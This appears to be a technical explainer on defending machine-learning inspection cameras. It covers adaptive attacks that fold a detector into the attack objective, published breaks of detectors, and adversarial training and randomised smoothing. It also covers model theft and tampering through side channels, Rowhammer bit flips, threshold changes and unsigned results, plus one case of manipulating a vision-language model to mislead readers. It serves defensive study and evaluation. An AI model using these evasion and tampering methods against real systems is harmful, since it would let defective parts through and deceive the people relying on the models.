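In most tests of detectors for adversarial images, the attacker tries to fool only the model. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and tries to defeat it too. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds that the attacker starts only after the defender has fixed every detail of the defence, so any later change calls for a new attack. This order is realistic for a factory, where an attacker may have years to study a camera whose detector stays the same.

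The paper also recommends running several attacks and counting the defense as having failed on a picture if any of them works. If two attacks each succeed on a different 30% of pictures, testing with either one alone would show 70% of pictures protected, but only 40% are protected against an attacker who can use both.

### Adding the detector to the attack

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, describe an ordinary attack as a search for the altered picture $x'$ that minimises

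$$\lVert x'-x\rVert^2+c\,\ell(x').$$

The first term keeps the change small. The second is a penalty that falls as the model moves towards the wrong answer the attacker wants, and $c$ sets the balance between the two. Suppose a detector computes a score $s(x')$ and raises an alarm above a threshold $\tau$. The attacker then adds a second penalty:

$$\lVert x'-x\rVert^2+c\,\bigl[\ell(x')+\max(s(x')-\tau,\,0)\bigr].$$

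The new term is zero until the detector's score exceeds the alarm threshold, then grows with the score. The gradient search that pushes the picture towards the wrong class now also pushes its score below the threshold.

The blur check on the linear model with 10,000 pixels worked because changes of 0.03 per pixel mostly vanished in the blurred copy. An attacker who knows about the blur can choose the direction of each pixel's change from the average weight of the 3×3 block around it, so that the changes survive. If the weights are random, these changes have only about 27% of the original effect at the same size, so the attacker has to change each pixel by about 0.08. The scores of the image and its blurred copy then both rise from −2 to about 0.2, leaving no difference for the detector to flag.

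In this example, the blur at least makes the attacker use larger changes. But when Carlini and Wagner attacked a network that blurs each picture before classifying it, they needed no larger changes than without the blur. They treated the blur as one more layer and attacked the whole network.

### Ten detectors in 2017, thirteen defences in 2020

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers and defeated all of them. One was a separate network trained to recognise altered pictures of handwritten digits. It caught 98% of attacks designed without considering it, but none of those designed to evade it, which needed changes only about 10% larger.

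The most resistant detector switched off random parts of the network and flagged pictures for which the network's answers varied. The first adaptive attack added this variation to the attacker's objective. The detector still caught 60% of the altered pictures, and would have seemed a fairly good defence if testing had stopped there. The second attack looked for pictures that got the same wrong answer from many copies of the network, each with random parts switched off, and it succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the changes had to be about five times as large as without the detector, but people still couldn't see them.

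Keeping the detector's parameters secret didn't help much either. Carlini and Wagner trained their own copy of one detector on half of the data and attacked that copy. The resulting images fooled a second copy, trained on the other half, 98% of the time.

Another detector worked on handwritten digits only because the border pixels in those images are almost always black and ordinary attacks changed them slightly. It failed on CIFAR-10. Inspection photographs often have a plain background too, so a detector could look good in a factory test for the same reason, and an attacker could defeat it by leaving the background unchanged.

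By 2020, nearly all new defences came with some kind of adaptive test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues picked thirteen defences from leading conferences, including several detectors, and circumvented all of them using known techniques. Many of the original tests had reused an attack written for another defence. Others had optimised an objective that didn't measure success, so the attack could fail even if the optimisation was perfect.

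One attack technique helps explain why distance from normal features is a weak sign of an attack. The attacker takes a genuine picture from the class that the network should wrongly assign to the input, then alters the input until its features inside the network match the picture's. A detector that looks for unusual features then finds ordinary ones.

*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) presents a tool that searches for a suitable attack by combining parts of earlier ones. On 10 of 24 defended models, it found 3% to 51% more adversarial samples than AutoAttack, the standard fixed set of four attacks, and it roughly matched or beat AutoAttack on the rest. These results suggest that Tramèr and colleagues went too far in concluding that adaptive attacks cannot be automated because each defence needs its own. A test laboratory could use such a tool as a first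 check, but a failed search is weak evidence that a skilled attacker would also fail.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that a robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier, although one too slow to use. Robust detection is therefore only slightly easier than robust classification. Researchers had often assumed a larger gap, because a detector only has to flag an adversarial input, not classify it correctly.

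The proof takes an honest picture $x$ with the correct label $y$, and a detector that either labels a picture or rejects it. It needs three premises:

1. The distance $d$ between pictures obeys the triangle inequality, which means that a detour through a third picture is never shorter than the direct route.
2. The detector accepts $x$ and labels it $y$.
3. For every altered picture within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$, the detector either rejects it or labels it $y$.

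Suppose an attacker changes $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$ to produce $\hat{x}$. The new classifier receives only $\hat{x}$ and runs the detector on it. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, the classifier returns the detector's label, which is correct by premise 3. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, the classifier searches all pictures within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts and returns that picture's label.

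The search always finds something, because $x$ itself lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it. The classifier may come across a different accepted picture $z$ first, but

$$d(x,z)\le d(x,\hat{x})+d(\hat{x},z)\le\frac{\varepsilon}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}=\varepsilon,$$

so premise 3 also covers $z$, and its label must be $y$. The classifier therefore withstands every change up to $\varepsilon/2$ without ever knowing which picture was the honest one.

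Suppose a picture is a single number, with an unaltered good part at 0 and $\varepsilon=8$. The detector labels values from −3 to 3 "good", rejects those between 3 and 10, and labels anything above 10 "defective". If the attacker moves the part to 4, the detector rejects it. The classifier then searches from 0 to 8, finds accepted values only between 0 and 3, and correctly returns "good". If the attacker moves the part to 7, the detector still rejects it, but the search now runs from 3 to 11 and may return "defective". This is why the classifier's guarantee covers only half the distance.

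An exhaustive search is far too slow for real pictures. If each of 10,000 pixels can change by up to 4/255 in either direction, each has nine possible values, so there are $9^{10{,}000}$ pictures to check. A gradient search is faster but can miss the pictures that the detector accepts.

### What the reduction shows

The result is most useful as a check on published claims. One detector for CIFAR-10 was claimed to withstand changes of Euclidean (L2) size 2.9 on 75% of pictures. By the proof, this implies a classifier that withstands changes of size 1.45 on 75% of pictures. The best classifier Tramèr knew of withstood changes of that size on only 30%. Of the 14 detectors he examined, 12 implied a classifier far better than any then available. Most had been tested only against fixed attacks, and researchers later broke several of them.

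Such a claim could still be true if unlimited computing made robust classification much easier. Tramèr says nobody knows whether it would, but he gives a reason to doubt it. Robust training on CIFAR-10 can already reach 100% accuracy on attacked training pictures but does much worse on new ones. The limit therefore seems to be a lack of data, and the slow search doesn't add any.

These results don't rule out detection. The proof also works in reverse, turning a classifier robust at $\varepsilon/2$ into a slow detector robust at $\varepsilon$, so a detector can cover changes about twice as large as a classifier can. Methods with mathematical guarantees show this pattern. On CIFAR-10, one classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% for changes up to 4/255, and a detector reached 37% for changes up to 8/255.

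The proof also doesn't cover marks on parts, because it requires a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, and the size of a mark doesn't. Two small stickers in opposite corners of a picture are each a small change, but a single patch that covers both has to cover nearly the whole picture.

### Evidence the attacker can't change

Tramèr's sceptical comparison assumes that the attacker can alter everything the detector uses. An inspection detector might also receive a height scan of each part from a laser scanner that the attacker can't reach. The theorem still applies, since the distance can cover any kind of input, but its conclusion is no longer surprising. The classifier it produces also uses the scan, and if the scan contains evidence of cracks, a classifier could find them from the scan alone and withstand any change to the photograph. The poor record of classifiers that use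 only photographs is then no reason to doubt the detector.

Suppose an attacker falsifies the reading from a tank's level sensor. An independent pressure sensor gives a second level, and an alarm sounds when the two differ by more than 20 mm. An attacker who knows this rule can add it to the attack's objective, but the false level still can't differ from the second reading by more than 20 mm without setting off the alarm.

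A water balance limits only how fast the error grows. The hourly check calculated earlier had an alarm limit of 85 mm, so an attacker who knows the limit but can't alter the flow meter readings could falsify the level reading by nearly 680 mm in an eight-hour shift.

Both limits come from fixed rules. If a neural network combines the photograph and the scan into one score, an attacker might find a change to the photograph that outweighs the scan. How large the benefit is in practice is still unknown.

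An attacker may also choose a goal that the independent evidence doesn't contradict. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) considers a hypothetical attacker who fully controls what a vision-language model perceives in a picture. If a user asks who died today and the model has access to live news, the attacker can't make it name a living billionaire, because the news doesn't support that answer. So the attacker shows people a headline about a billionaire's death, alters the picture so that the model perceives a photograph of the man, and asks only who he is. The model names him, and readers wrongly conclude that he has died. In a plant, the laser scanner could confirm that a part has no cracks while the attacker hides that it is the wrong colour.

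### A verifier trained on attacks against itself

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, built a detector with adaptive attacks in mind. They leave the original classifier unchanged and train a second network, the verifier, that starts as a copy of it. The detector raises an alarm if the verifier gives the classifier's answer too low a probability. Each class has its own threshold, chosen so that about 5% of clean pictures trigger an alarm.

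The verifier trains on pictures altered to meet three goals at once: the classifier gives a chosen wrong answer, the verifier fails to give the right one, and the activations inside the classifier resemble the wrong class's signature, meaning the activations typical of genuine pictures from that class. The verifier learns to recover the original label from each altered picture. The signatures are used only during training.

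The table shows the results when the attacker knew both networks. The PGD attack could change each colour value by up to 8/255, as in training. The CW-style attack could make a total change with an L2 norm of up to 3.0. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Pictures | PGD attacks caught | PGD attacks that got through | CW-style attacks caught | CW-style attacks that got through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
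| CIFAR-10 | 39% | 57% | 3% | 96% |
| SVHN | 42% | 57% | 2% | 95% |
| STL-10 | 47% | 51% | 62% | 38% |

The shares caught and missed don't quite add up to 100%, probably because the share caught is measured with a single threshold at exactly 5% false positives and the share missed with a separate threshold for each class.

Against PGD, the verifier was much better than simpler detectors. When the attacker targeted detectors based on confidence, energy scores, a simplified Mahalanobis distance or activations, 97% to 100% of attacks evaded detection. These detectors often scored attacked images as more normal than clean ones. On CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis detector's AUC fell below 0.01.

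The improvement came from training on adaptive attacks. Without that training, 99.8% of attacks on CIFAR-10 got through. The signatures made detection slightly worse, since 57% of PGD attacks got through with them and 51% without them. However, they helped the verifier classify clean CIFAR-10 pictures more accurately.

The detector failed against the CW-style attack on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, flagging a smaller share of attacked pictures than the 5% of clean pictures it flags by mistake. Picture size may explain why STL-10 was different. If each of a picture's $n$ colour values changes by 8/255, the L2 size of the change is $\sqrt{n}\times8/255$. For CIFAR-10, with $32\times32\times3$ values, this is 1.7, so a limit of 3.0 allows much larger changes than any in the verifier's training. STL-10 pictures normally have $96\times96\times3$ values, which gives 5.2, so the 3.0 limit is then stricter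 than the 8/255 limit.

If that is the reason, the 62% is not evidence that the verifier handles a new kind of attack on larger pictures. It also means that an L2 limit in a supplier's test report can't be interpreted without the picture size. Changing every pixel of a million-pixel grey inspection photograph by 8/255, for example, gives an L2 size of 31.

The attacker can also try again. If 57% of attempts get through and the attempts are independent, at least one of three succeeds 92% of the time. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about a defence that stops 95% of attempts. By the same arithmetic, an attacker who tested 45 independent variants beforehand on an identical camera would have a 90% chance of finding at least one that gets through.

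### Training on attacked pictures

The main alternative is to make the classifier itself robust. Adversarial training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average of the worst error an attacker can cause:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell\bigl(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\bigr)\Bigr].$$

At each step, the trainer attacks the current network with PGD and then updates it to label the attacked pictures correctly. PatchGuard, the robust defect detector mentioned earlier, used this kind of training.

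*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models, the newest from 2024. "Robust accuracy" is the share of pictures a model still classifies correctly under attack.

| Pictures and limit | Best robust accuracy | Same model on clean pictures | Average loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 7.9 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 8.5 points |

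The last column averages over the models that Bunzel could compare with an ordinary network of identical design. The same loss of accuracy on an inspection line would mean about eight more mistakes per hundred parts.

The records may also be a little too high, because they come from AutoAttack rather than from attacks designed for each model. The leading CIFAR-10 model uses an extra step called MeanSparse, which filters out small variations in the network's features. *MeanSparse* (2024) reports an adaptive attack on a small network with this step. Robust accuracy was 53.6% to 55.3%, compared with 51.6% without the step, but only the step's developers ran this test.

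An adversarially trained network runs as fast as an ordinary one of the same design, which makes it attractive for small devices, but the manufacturer needs more computation to train it. The ImageNet models in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) were trained on attacks found in three steps. Each step takes one gradient computation, and updating the network takes another, so training takes roughly four times as much computation as ordinary training. With ten steps, it takes about eleven times as much.

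However, the best results come from large networks. A very wide network with 94 layers holds the CIFAR-10 record. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports 47% for an 18-layer network, which is closer to what a camera could run. That figure falls to 22% when the limit rises to 16/255.

This small network is a useful comparison for the verifier, which also has 18 layers. A picture counts as protected only if the classifier gets it right, the detector accepts it when clean, and the attack fails. On CIFAR-10, the classifier is wrong on 6.6% of clean pictures, the detector falsely rejects 5.6%, and 57.2% of attacks succeed. Tramèr's method subtracts all three from 100%, which leaves about 31% protected. Multiplying the shares that survive each stage, as if the errors were independent, gives 38%. Neither result is high enough to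 be suspicious, as those of the 12 detectors were, but both are below the 47% for a single adversarially trained network, which needs half the computing at run time.

The attacks weren't the same, so the comparison is rough. The verifier's advantage is that, apart from false alarms, it leaves the original classifier's accuracy on clean pictures almost intact. A plant that can cheaply recheck rejected parts might prefer the verifier, while one with no time for rechecking would be better off with the robust network.

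### Averaging over random noise

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee that holds against every attack within its limit, including adaptive ones. The device makes many copies of a picture, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, classifies them all, and returns the most common answer.

The guarantee rests on the overlap between two noise clouds, one around the honest picture and one around the altered picture. Suppose a share $p$ of noisy copies of the honest picture get the label "defective". If an attacker makes a change with L2 size $r$, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which also lies behind the likelihood-ratio attack on training data, shows that this share can't fall below

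$$\Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/\sigma\bigr),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. "Defective" stays the majority answer as long as this is above one half, i.e. as long as

$$r<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

The device can only estimate $p$ from a limited number of copies. The table gives the best case, in which every copy gets the same label. It assumes $\sigma=0.25$ on a scale from black (0) to white (1), a guarantee with 99.9% confidence, and a small processor that needs 5 ms per copy.

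| Noisy copies | Guaranteed L2 limit | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.5 seconds |
| 1,000 | 0.62 | 5 seconds |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 50 seconds |
| 100,000 | 0.95 | More than 8 minutes |

A line that inspects 100,000 parts a day has 0.86 seconds for each, enough for about 170 copies. The guarantee also covers only small changes to pictures of a realistic size. If an attacker spreads an L2 change of 0.62 evenly over 10,000 pixels, each pixel changes by only 1.6/255. A mark that changes 100 pixels by 0.5 has an L2 size of 5, far above every limit in the table.

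More noise raises the limit, but a standard deviation of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, and noise that strong could easily hide a hairline crack. The network can cope with this noise only if it is trained on noisy pictures. The share of parts that would get both the right answer and a useful guarantee depends on how steady the network's answers are under noise, and a plant would have to measure this on its own photographs.

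A smoothed classifier can also serve as a detector that raises an alarm whenever it can't guarantee that its answer stays the same for all changes to the picture up to a chosen limit. Suppose it guarantees the right answer for a clean picture and raises no alarm for an altered copy. If the two pictures are less than twice the limit apart, the point halfway between them lies within both guarantees, so both pictures must have the same label. The detector therefore withstands changes up to twice the limit, but it also raises a false alarm for every clean picture whose answer it can't guarantee.

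## Theft and tampering of models on smart terminals

A robust classifier protects a production line only if the camera still runs it unaltered. The camera is a smart terminal, a device that runs a learned model itself, as a headset, phone or robot can.

An edge server may run the same model as a smart terminal, but it is a general-purpose computer that receives data over the network from other devices, often on several production lines. The plant can also keep it in a locked room. A programmable logic controller that runs a small model is still a controller, because its main job is to operate valves and motors in a fixed cycle.

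Usage of the term "smart terminal" varies, though. *端侧大模型安全风险与治理研究* (2025), a report on large models in end devices by the Chinese think tank 赛迪研究院, also includes industrial edge nodes. It notes that many phone assistants with a supposedly local model still send difficult tasks to the cloud. A headset that works this way sends pictures of the plant to the cloud, even if its own model never leaves the device.

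### What an attacker can reach in an inspection camera

| Part of the camera | What it holds or does | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Model file, settings, saved pictures | Copy the model or change the settings |
| Memory | Weights in use, current picture | Copy or alter the weights |
| Debug port | Lets engineers inspect the processor | Read memory or load other software |
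| Updates | Replace the software and the model | Install an altered model |
| Sensor | Lens, image chip and cable | Feed in altered pictures |
| Network services | Settings page, picture feed, results | Watch production or change the results |

Attackers can target the settings as well as the weights. If a camera rejects parts with a defect score above 0.5, an attacker can raise that threshold to 0.99 and let most defects through without changing the model. Any check for tampering therefore has to cover the settings too.

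Physical access to smart terminals is often easy. 赛迪研究院 notes that industrial edge nodes tend to be in places with weak physical protection, and that an unprotected USB or debug port can let someone take data or install malware. A camera above a conveyor is at least as exposed. However, a newly bought camera contains only the manufacturer's general model. To steal a model the plant has trained on its own parts, an attacker needs a camera from that plant, such as one it has sent away for repair or thrown out without erasing.

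### Copying the file or imitating the model

The simplest way to steal a model is to copy its file. A network with 5 million weights of 8 bits each takes up about 5 MB, which a USB connection can transfer in about a second. If the file is encrypted, the thief can look for the weights in memory instead, since the device has to decrypt them before using them.

An attacker who can't access the model file can still imitate the model by querying the camera and training a substitute on its outputs. This is very easy for a simple model. The backdoored inspection model described earlier computed its score as $2-5\times\text{crack}+6\times\text{mark}$. A plain part scores 2, a cracked one −3 and a marked one 8, so three queries reveal all three parameters.

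Copying the network from the camera's answers takes far longer if the network is large and the camera only accepts or rejects parts. Each answer then gives at most one bit of information, while 5 million 8-bit weights can hold 40 million bits. An exact copy would therefore need roughly 40 million answers at minimum, which take 46 days at ten pictures per second. A substitute that agrees with the camera on most realistic parts may need far fewer answers. Hiding the numerical score is a simple way to slow the attacker down, but it also removes information that engineers could use to diagnose mistakes.

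### Reading weights from electromagnetic emissions

Weights can also leak through side channels such as electromagnetic emissions. In *BarraCUDA* (2023, presented at USENIX Security in 2025), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues used these emissions to recover weights from two small Nvidia computers for edge devices, the Jetson Nano and Jetson Orin Nano.

The attack works because a processor adds up a network's weighted inputs in steps:

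$$s_j=s_{j-1}+w_jx_j.$$

The attacker knows the input $x_j$ and has computed the previous sum $s_{j-1}$, so only the weight $w_j$ is unknown. For each possible weight, the attacker calculates the new sum and counts the ones in its binary form, because the emission varies slightly with that count. After many inputs, the right weight is the one whose predicted counts best fit the measured emissions.

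Suppose the first weight is either 3 or 5. The table shows the sum that each would produce for two different inputs.

| Input | If the weight is 3 | If the weight is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 = 1001, two ones | 15 = 1111, four ones |
| 5 | 15 = 1111, four ones | 25 = 11001, three ones |

If the emission is stronger for input 5 than for input 3, the weight is probably 3. In practice, noise from many parallel calculations obscures the signal, so the attack takes up to millions of measurements.

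Horvath and colleagues tested it on versions of EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier.

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each weight | 16 bits | 8 bits |
| Time to collect measurements | 10 days | 1 day |
| Most measurements needed | 20 million | 3 million |
| Computing time per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564, from two layers | 316, from one layer |

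They had to open the device, remove its heat sink and place a probe next to the electronics. They also had to know the network's architecture and its inputs, and they practised on an identical device.

Horvath and colleagues didn't recover the whole model because that would have taken more computing power than they had. Recovering 5 million weights at six minutes each would take 57 years on one computer, or three weeks on 1,000. They think a well-funded company or a state could do it. The 8-bit version is harder to attack in deeper layers because the chip adds four products in one step. The attacker therefore has to guess four weights together, which gives about 4.3 billion combinations instead of 256. Inputs that set three of the four products to zero avoid this problem, but it isn't clear whether an attacker can arrange them for deeper layers.

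The position of the recovered layers also matters, because many manufacturers retrain a public network, and its early layers may change little. If so, the parameters in those layers are the easiest to recover but also the least secret.

Nvidia acknowledged the findings and advised users to follow its guidelines on preventing physical access. A plant can follow them for a camera on its own production line, but a manufacturer can't for cameras it has sold.

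### Recovering the architecture

BarraCUDA assumes that the attacker knows the model's architecture. In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) recovered a model's architecture from Google's Edge TPU, a chip for running models on small devices. They attacked a Coral Dev Board, a single-board computer that contains the chip.

The attack recovers the model one layer at a time. For each layer, the attacker runs candidate layers with different settings on the same chip, records their emissions and picks the one whose emissions best match the unknown model's. There are 5,530 combinations of settings, and recovering a layer takes about three hours. The 28-layer MobileNet V1 would take about three and a half days, and the largest model tested, with 242 layers, about a month.

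Across 18 real models, the attack correctly recovered an average of 99.91% of settings such as the type and size of a layer, and it made no mistakes on 14 of the models. In one error, it counted 963 nodes in a layer that had 965. The attack doesn't recover weights at all, and it doesn't fully recover how layers connect. Where a network joins the outputs of two earlier layers end to end, Kurian and colleagues assumed that the attacker would correctly guess which two.

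The attacker must have physical access to the chip and be able to run other models on it. That is easy on a development board, but a sealed camera might accept only models signed by its manufacturer. The attacker could perhaps record the candidate layers on a separate board with the same chip, though differences between the boards might make the matches less reliable.

In principle, an attacker could use TPUXtract to find a model's architecture and a method like BarraCUDA's to find its weights. But the two attacks target different chips, and neither study recovered a complete model from a single device.

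### Changing weights in memory

Rowhammer is a way to alter memory without writing to it. A memory chip stores bits as electric charge in rows of cells. Rapidly and repeatedly reading one row makes charge leak from neighbouring rows, and some of their bits flip.

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) produced the first Rowhammer bit flips in the memory of a separate graphics card, the Nvidia A6000 workstation card. The attacker has an ordinary user account and shares the card with the victim. The attack produced only eight flips across the four memory banks tested, but one was enough to ruin a model.

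In the 16-bit format these models used, a number has the value

$$\pm2^{e-15}\left(1+\frac{m}{1024}\right).$$

Changing the highest bit of the exponent $e$ from 0 to 1 adds 16 to $e$, which multiplies the number by 65,536. A weight of 0.5 becomes 32,768 and outweighs everything else in the calculation. One such flip in each of five image classifiers, the most damaging of up to 50 attempts per model, cut their average accuracy from 71% to about 0.1%. Flips in less important bits had almost no effect.

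A plant would soon notice this sabotage because the camera's answers would be useless. To make a model accept one particular defect, an attacker would have to change carefully chosen bits. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work that planted backdoors with bit flips, but their own attack didn't try this.

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that let the card repair a single flipped bit in any 16-byte block. On the A6000, it slowed machine-learning programs by 3–10% and used about 6.5% of the memory. It stops GPUHammer, and Nvidia recommended it as the main defence.

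*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) overcame that defence about a year later. It raised the number of flips on the A6000 from 16 to about 114,000 per gigabyte by hammering the important rows harder than the decoy rows, which divert the chip's built-in protection. At that rate, two or three flips sometimes land in the same block. Error correction can detect two flips but not repair them. With three, it may miss the error or "correct" the wrong bit.

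With error correction switched on, the attack crashed the A6000 about once an hour. If recovery takes 20 minutes, as it can in the cloud, an attacker who keeps restarting the attack can keep the card out of service a quarter of the time. Lin and colleagues also took full control of the computer. After detecting a double flip, the card takes about 10 milliseconds to shut down the running programs, and the attacker's program can use the corrupted data in that time. Nvidia learned of the attack in April 2026 and asked the researchers to keep it secret until 25 August, when it planned to publish a security notice.

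| Attack | Access needed | Result | Shown on terminal hardware? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BarraCUDA | Opened device, probe, known architecture and inputs | Weights from one or two layers | Yes, Jetson boards |
| TPUXtract | Opened device, probe, ability to run other models | Layer settings but no weights | Yes, Coral board |
| GPUHammer | User account on a shared card without error correction | Ruined accuracy | No, workstation card |
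| GPUThor | User account on the card, even with error correction | Crashes, control of the computer | No, workstation cards |

The memory attacks are a more immediate concern for an edge server that runs several suppliers' software on one graphics card than for a camera. Most cameras run only their manufacturer's software, so an attacker would first have to break in, and could then overwrite the weights directly. Phones, however, run programs from many sources, and earlier researchers used Rowhammer to take control of mobile devices.

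GPUHammer produced no bit flips on an A100 server card or an RTX 3080 laptop card. This is weak evidence that those cards are safe, because a better attack produced about 7,000 times as many flips as GPUHammer on the A6000.

### What a thief gains

Stealing a model saves a rival months of work. It also gives the attacker white-box access, which makes it easier to find a mark that gets past both the model and its detector. 赛迪研究院 gives the example of products with small flaws that are designed to pass an AI inspection.

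A thief can also test the copy for leaks of training data, and the plant's operators can't see these tests. The copy gives the thief exact scores, while the real camera might only show whether it accepts or rejects an input.

Knowing only a model's architecture may help an attacker. In the poisoning tests on SWaT, data designed for one kind of network failed against another, so an attacker who knows which kind the target uses can avoid designing data for the wrong one.

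The damage from a stolen model also lasts, because the owner has to train a new model and install it on every camera, whereas a stolen password can be changed in minutes. Even then, some of the marks that fooled the old model may still work if the new one is trained on mostly the same pictures.

### Secure boot, signed updates and encrypted weights

With secure boot, the processor starts with a small program that the manufacturer has fixed in the chip. This program checks the digital signature of the next one before running it, and each later program does the same, up to the inspection software. If these checks also cover the model file and its settings, an attacker can't permanently replace them without the manufacturer's signing key. Secure boot doesn't stop anyone from copying the model, and it doesn't help if the signed software has a flaw.

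Signed updates apply the same check to new versions. The camera must also reject old versions, which still have valid signatures, because an attacker could install one to bring back a flaw the manufacturer has fixed.

A check at start-up also can't detect a weight that changes later in memory. The camera can recheck the weights once a minute while it runs, but on a line that inspects 100,000 parts a day, a corrupted model could still inspect up to about 69 parts between checks. The line would have to hold each minute's parts until the next check has passed.

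Encrypting the weights protects a camera's model if someone removes the storage chip or copies the file. But the camera has to store the key, and an attacker who controls its software can often make it decrypt the model. Giving each camera its own key prevents a thief from using one camera's key to decrypt another's files. Separate keys don't help once the thief has a decrypted copy, since all cameras of that type may contain the same model.

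### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment isolates its code and data even from the device's operating system. If the whole model runs inside it, an intruder who takes over the camera's ordinary software still can't read or change the weights directly. This is the best protection against copying the model from memory, but it has several limits.

Isolation only controls which software can read the memory. An attacker can still send pictures and imitate the model from its answers, and the chip still emits electromagnetic signals. BarraCUDA didn't need access to the Jetson's memory, so isolating the calculation alone wouldn't have stopped it.

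If the data leave the processor for a separate memory chip, someone with physical access can also attach equipment to the wires between the two. Encryption hides the contents, but if the same value in the same place always looks the same when encrypted, an observer can see when it recurs. Unless the processor also checks that the data are fresh, an attacker can replace the current encrypted value with an old one.

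Side channels need their own defences, such as shielding, added noise or a random order of calculation. If a weight's calculation can happen at any of ten moments, the useful signal at each moment is about a tenth as strong, and an attacker who watches one moment needs roughly 100 times as many measurements. A 10-day attack on the Jetson Nano would then take almost three years. An attacker who adds up the signals from all ten moments needs only about ten times as many measurements, which would take a little over three months. The random order also slows the calculation, which may be a problem on a fast production line. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) looks at how to add side-channel protection to Edge TPUs.

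On small devices, the trusted part often has little memory and can't use the chip that speeds up the network. Manufacturers may therefore run only some of the network's layers in the trusted part and the rest outside it. *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) examines the security of this split.

To gauge the danger roughly, suppose a model has 5 million weights and only its last layer, with 10,000 weights, runs in the trusted part. An attacker copies the rest. The protected layer holds at most 80,000 bits, so by the earlier estimate the minimum time for an exact copy drops from 46 days to about two hours. If the layer returns an exact, unprocessed score, 10,000 suitable pictures give 10,000 equations, enough to solve for all its weights.

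Hiding a different layer may not help if the manufacturer started from a public network. The attacker can replace the hidden weights with the public ones and adjust them until the copy gives the same answers as the camera. It would be safer to hide every weight that depends on private training data. For example, the manufacturer could leave a public network unchanged and exposed, and train small additional layers that stay hidden. An intruder could still alter the public network to change what the hidden layers receive, so the device would have to check that network for tampering too.

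Server enclaves, the equivalent for data centres, can also prevent some attacks by one customer on another's memory. Nvidia's confidential computing mode gives a whole graphics card to one protected virtual machine, which prevents the card sharing that the GPUHammer attack relies on.

### Flaws outside the model

Ordinary software flaws can bypass all of these protections. In 2020, a flaw involving Xiaomi cameras let users see images from other people's homes on a Google Nest Hub, a smart display, according to 赛迪研究院. Encrypting the model's weights or running it in a trusted execution environment wouldn't have prevented this, because the images leaked through the service that delivers them to users. A similar flaw in a factory camera could show a competitor an unreleased product.

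An attacker can also change the model's output after it is produced. Suppose the model correctly labels a part "defective" and the camera sends this result over the network to the machine that removes bad parts. If the message is unsigned, an intruder on the network can change it to "good". This attack requires no adversarial sample or knowledge of the model, and testing the model alone would not reveal it.

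Weak passwords are an even simpler way in. 赛迪研究院 reports that many smart-home devices leave the factory with weak default passwords or don't require owners to change them. If an inspection camera has the same weakness, anyone who can reach its settings page may be able to raise the defect threshold. The plant can fix this in a few minutes by setting a strong password and switching off unused network services.

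## What a security evaluation of a smart terminal can show

A factory can't easily find out for itself whether an inspection camera rejects altered software or whether a printed mark fools the camera's model. It needs a security evaluation, which is a structured test of a product's stated security claims against a specified attacker.

### Object, claim, attacker and assurance

The object of an evaluation is the hardware, software and manuals that the evaluators examine. Under the Common Criteria (2022), the main international standard, it can be a whole product or part of one, but nobody should present the evaluation of a part as an evaluation of the whole. If the object is the camera's processor and its secure boot, for example, a pass doesn't show whether the AI model is secure. Patel (2026), in *SoK*, points out that a manufacturer can also shrink the object by assigning a security function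 to the product's surroundings. If the manufacturer states that the plant's server checks passwords, the evaluators assume that this works and don't test it.

A security evaluation of a smart terminal has to start from a claim specific enough for a test to disprove, such as "someone who has the camera for a day can't copy its model" rather than "the camera is secure."

Evaluators attack the product only as hard as the assumed attacker could. Under the Common Criteria, they rate an attack by the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity and equipment it needs. A weakness that only a stronger attacker could exploit counts as a residual vulnerability, and the product can still pass. The evaluators list these weaknesses in a technical report, but according to Patel the report is not published, so a buyer may never see them.

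Assurance means the grounds for confidence that the product meets its claims. The Common Criteria define seven levels of assurance. Evaluators imitate an attacker of basic strength at levels 2 and 3, enhanced-basic at level 4, moderate at level 5 and high at levels 6 and 7. Higher levels also require more evidence about the design, which is the main difference between levels 6 and 7. A higher level means a more thorough evaluation, not necessarily more protection, so a camera could reach a high level for one very narrow claim.

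### Accuracy tests, penetration tests, certificates and monitoring

An accuracy test measures how often the camera is right about ordinary parts. It gives little evidence of how the camera would perform against an attacker, who would choose unusual parts.

A security evaluation normally includes a penetration test, in which specialists try to break the product's protections. The evaluators also study the design, the manuals and, at most evaluation levels, how the product reaches the customer. They document each attack so that another team can repeat it. A penetration test without stated security claims to check may produce a list of vulnerabilities but no verdict on the product.

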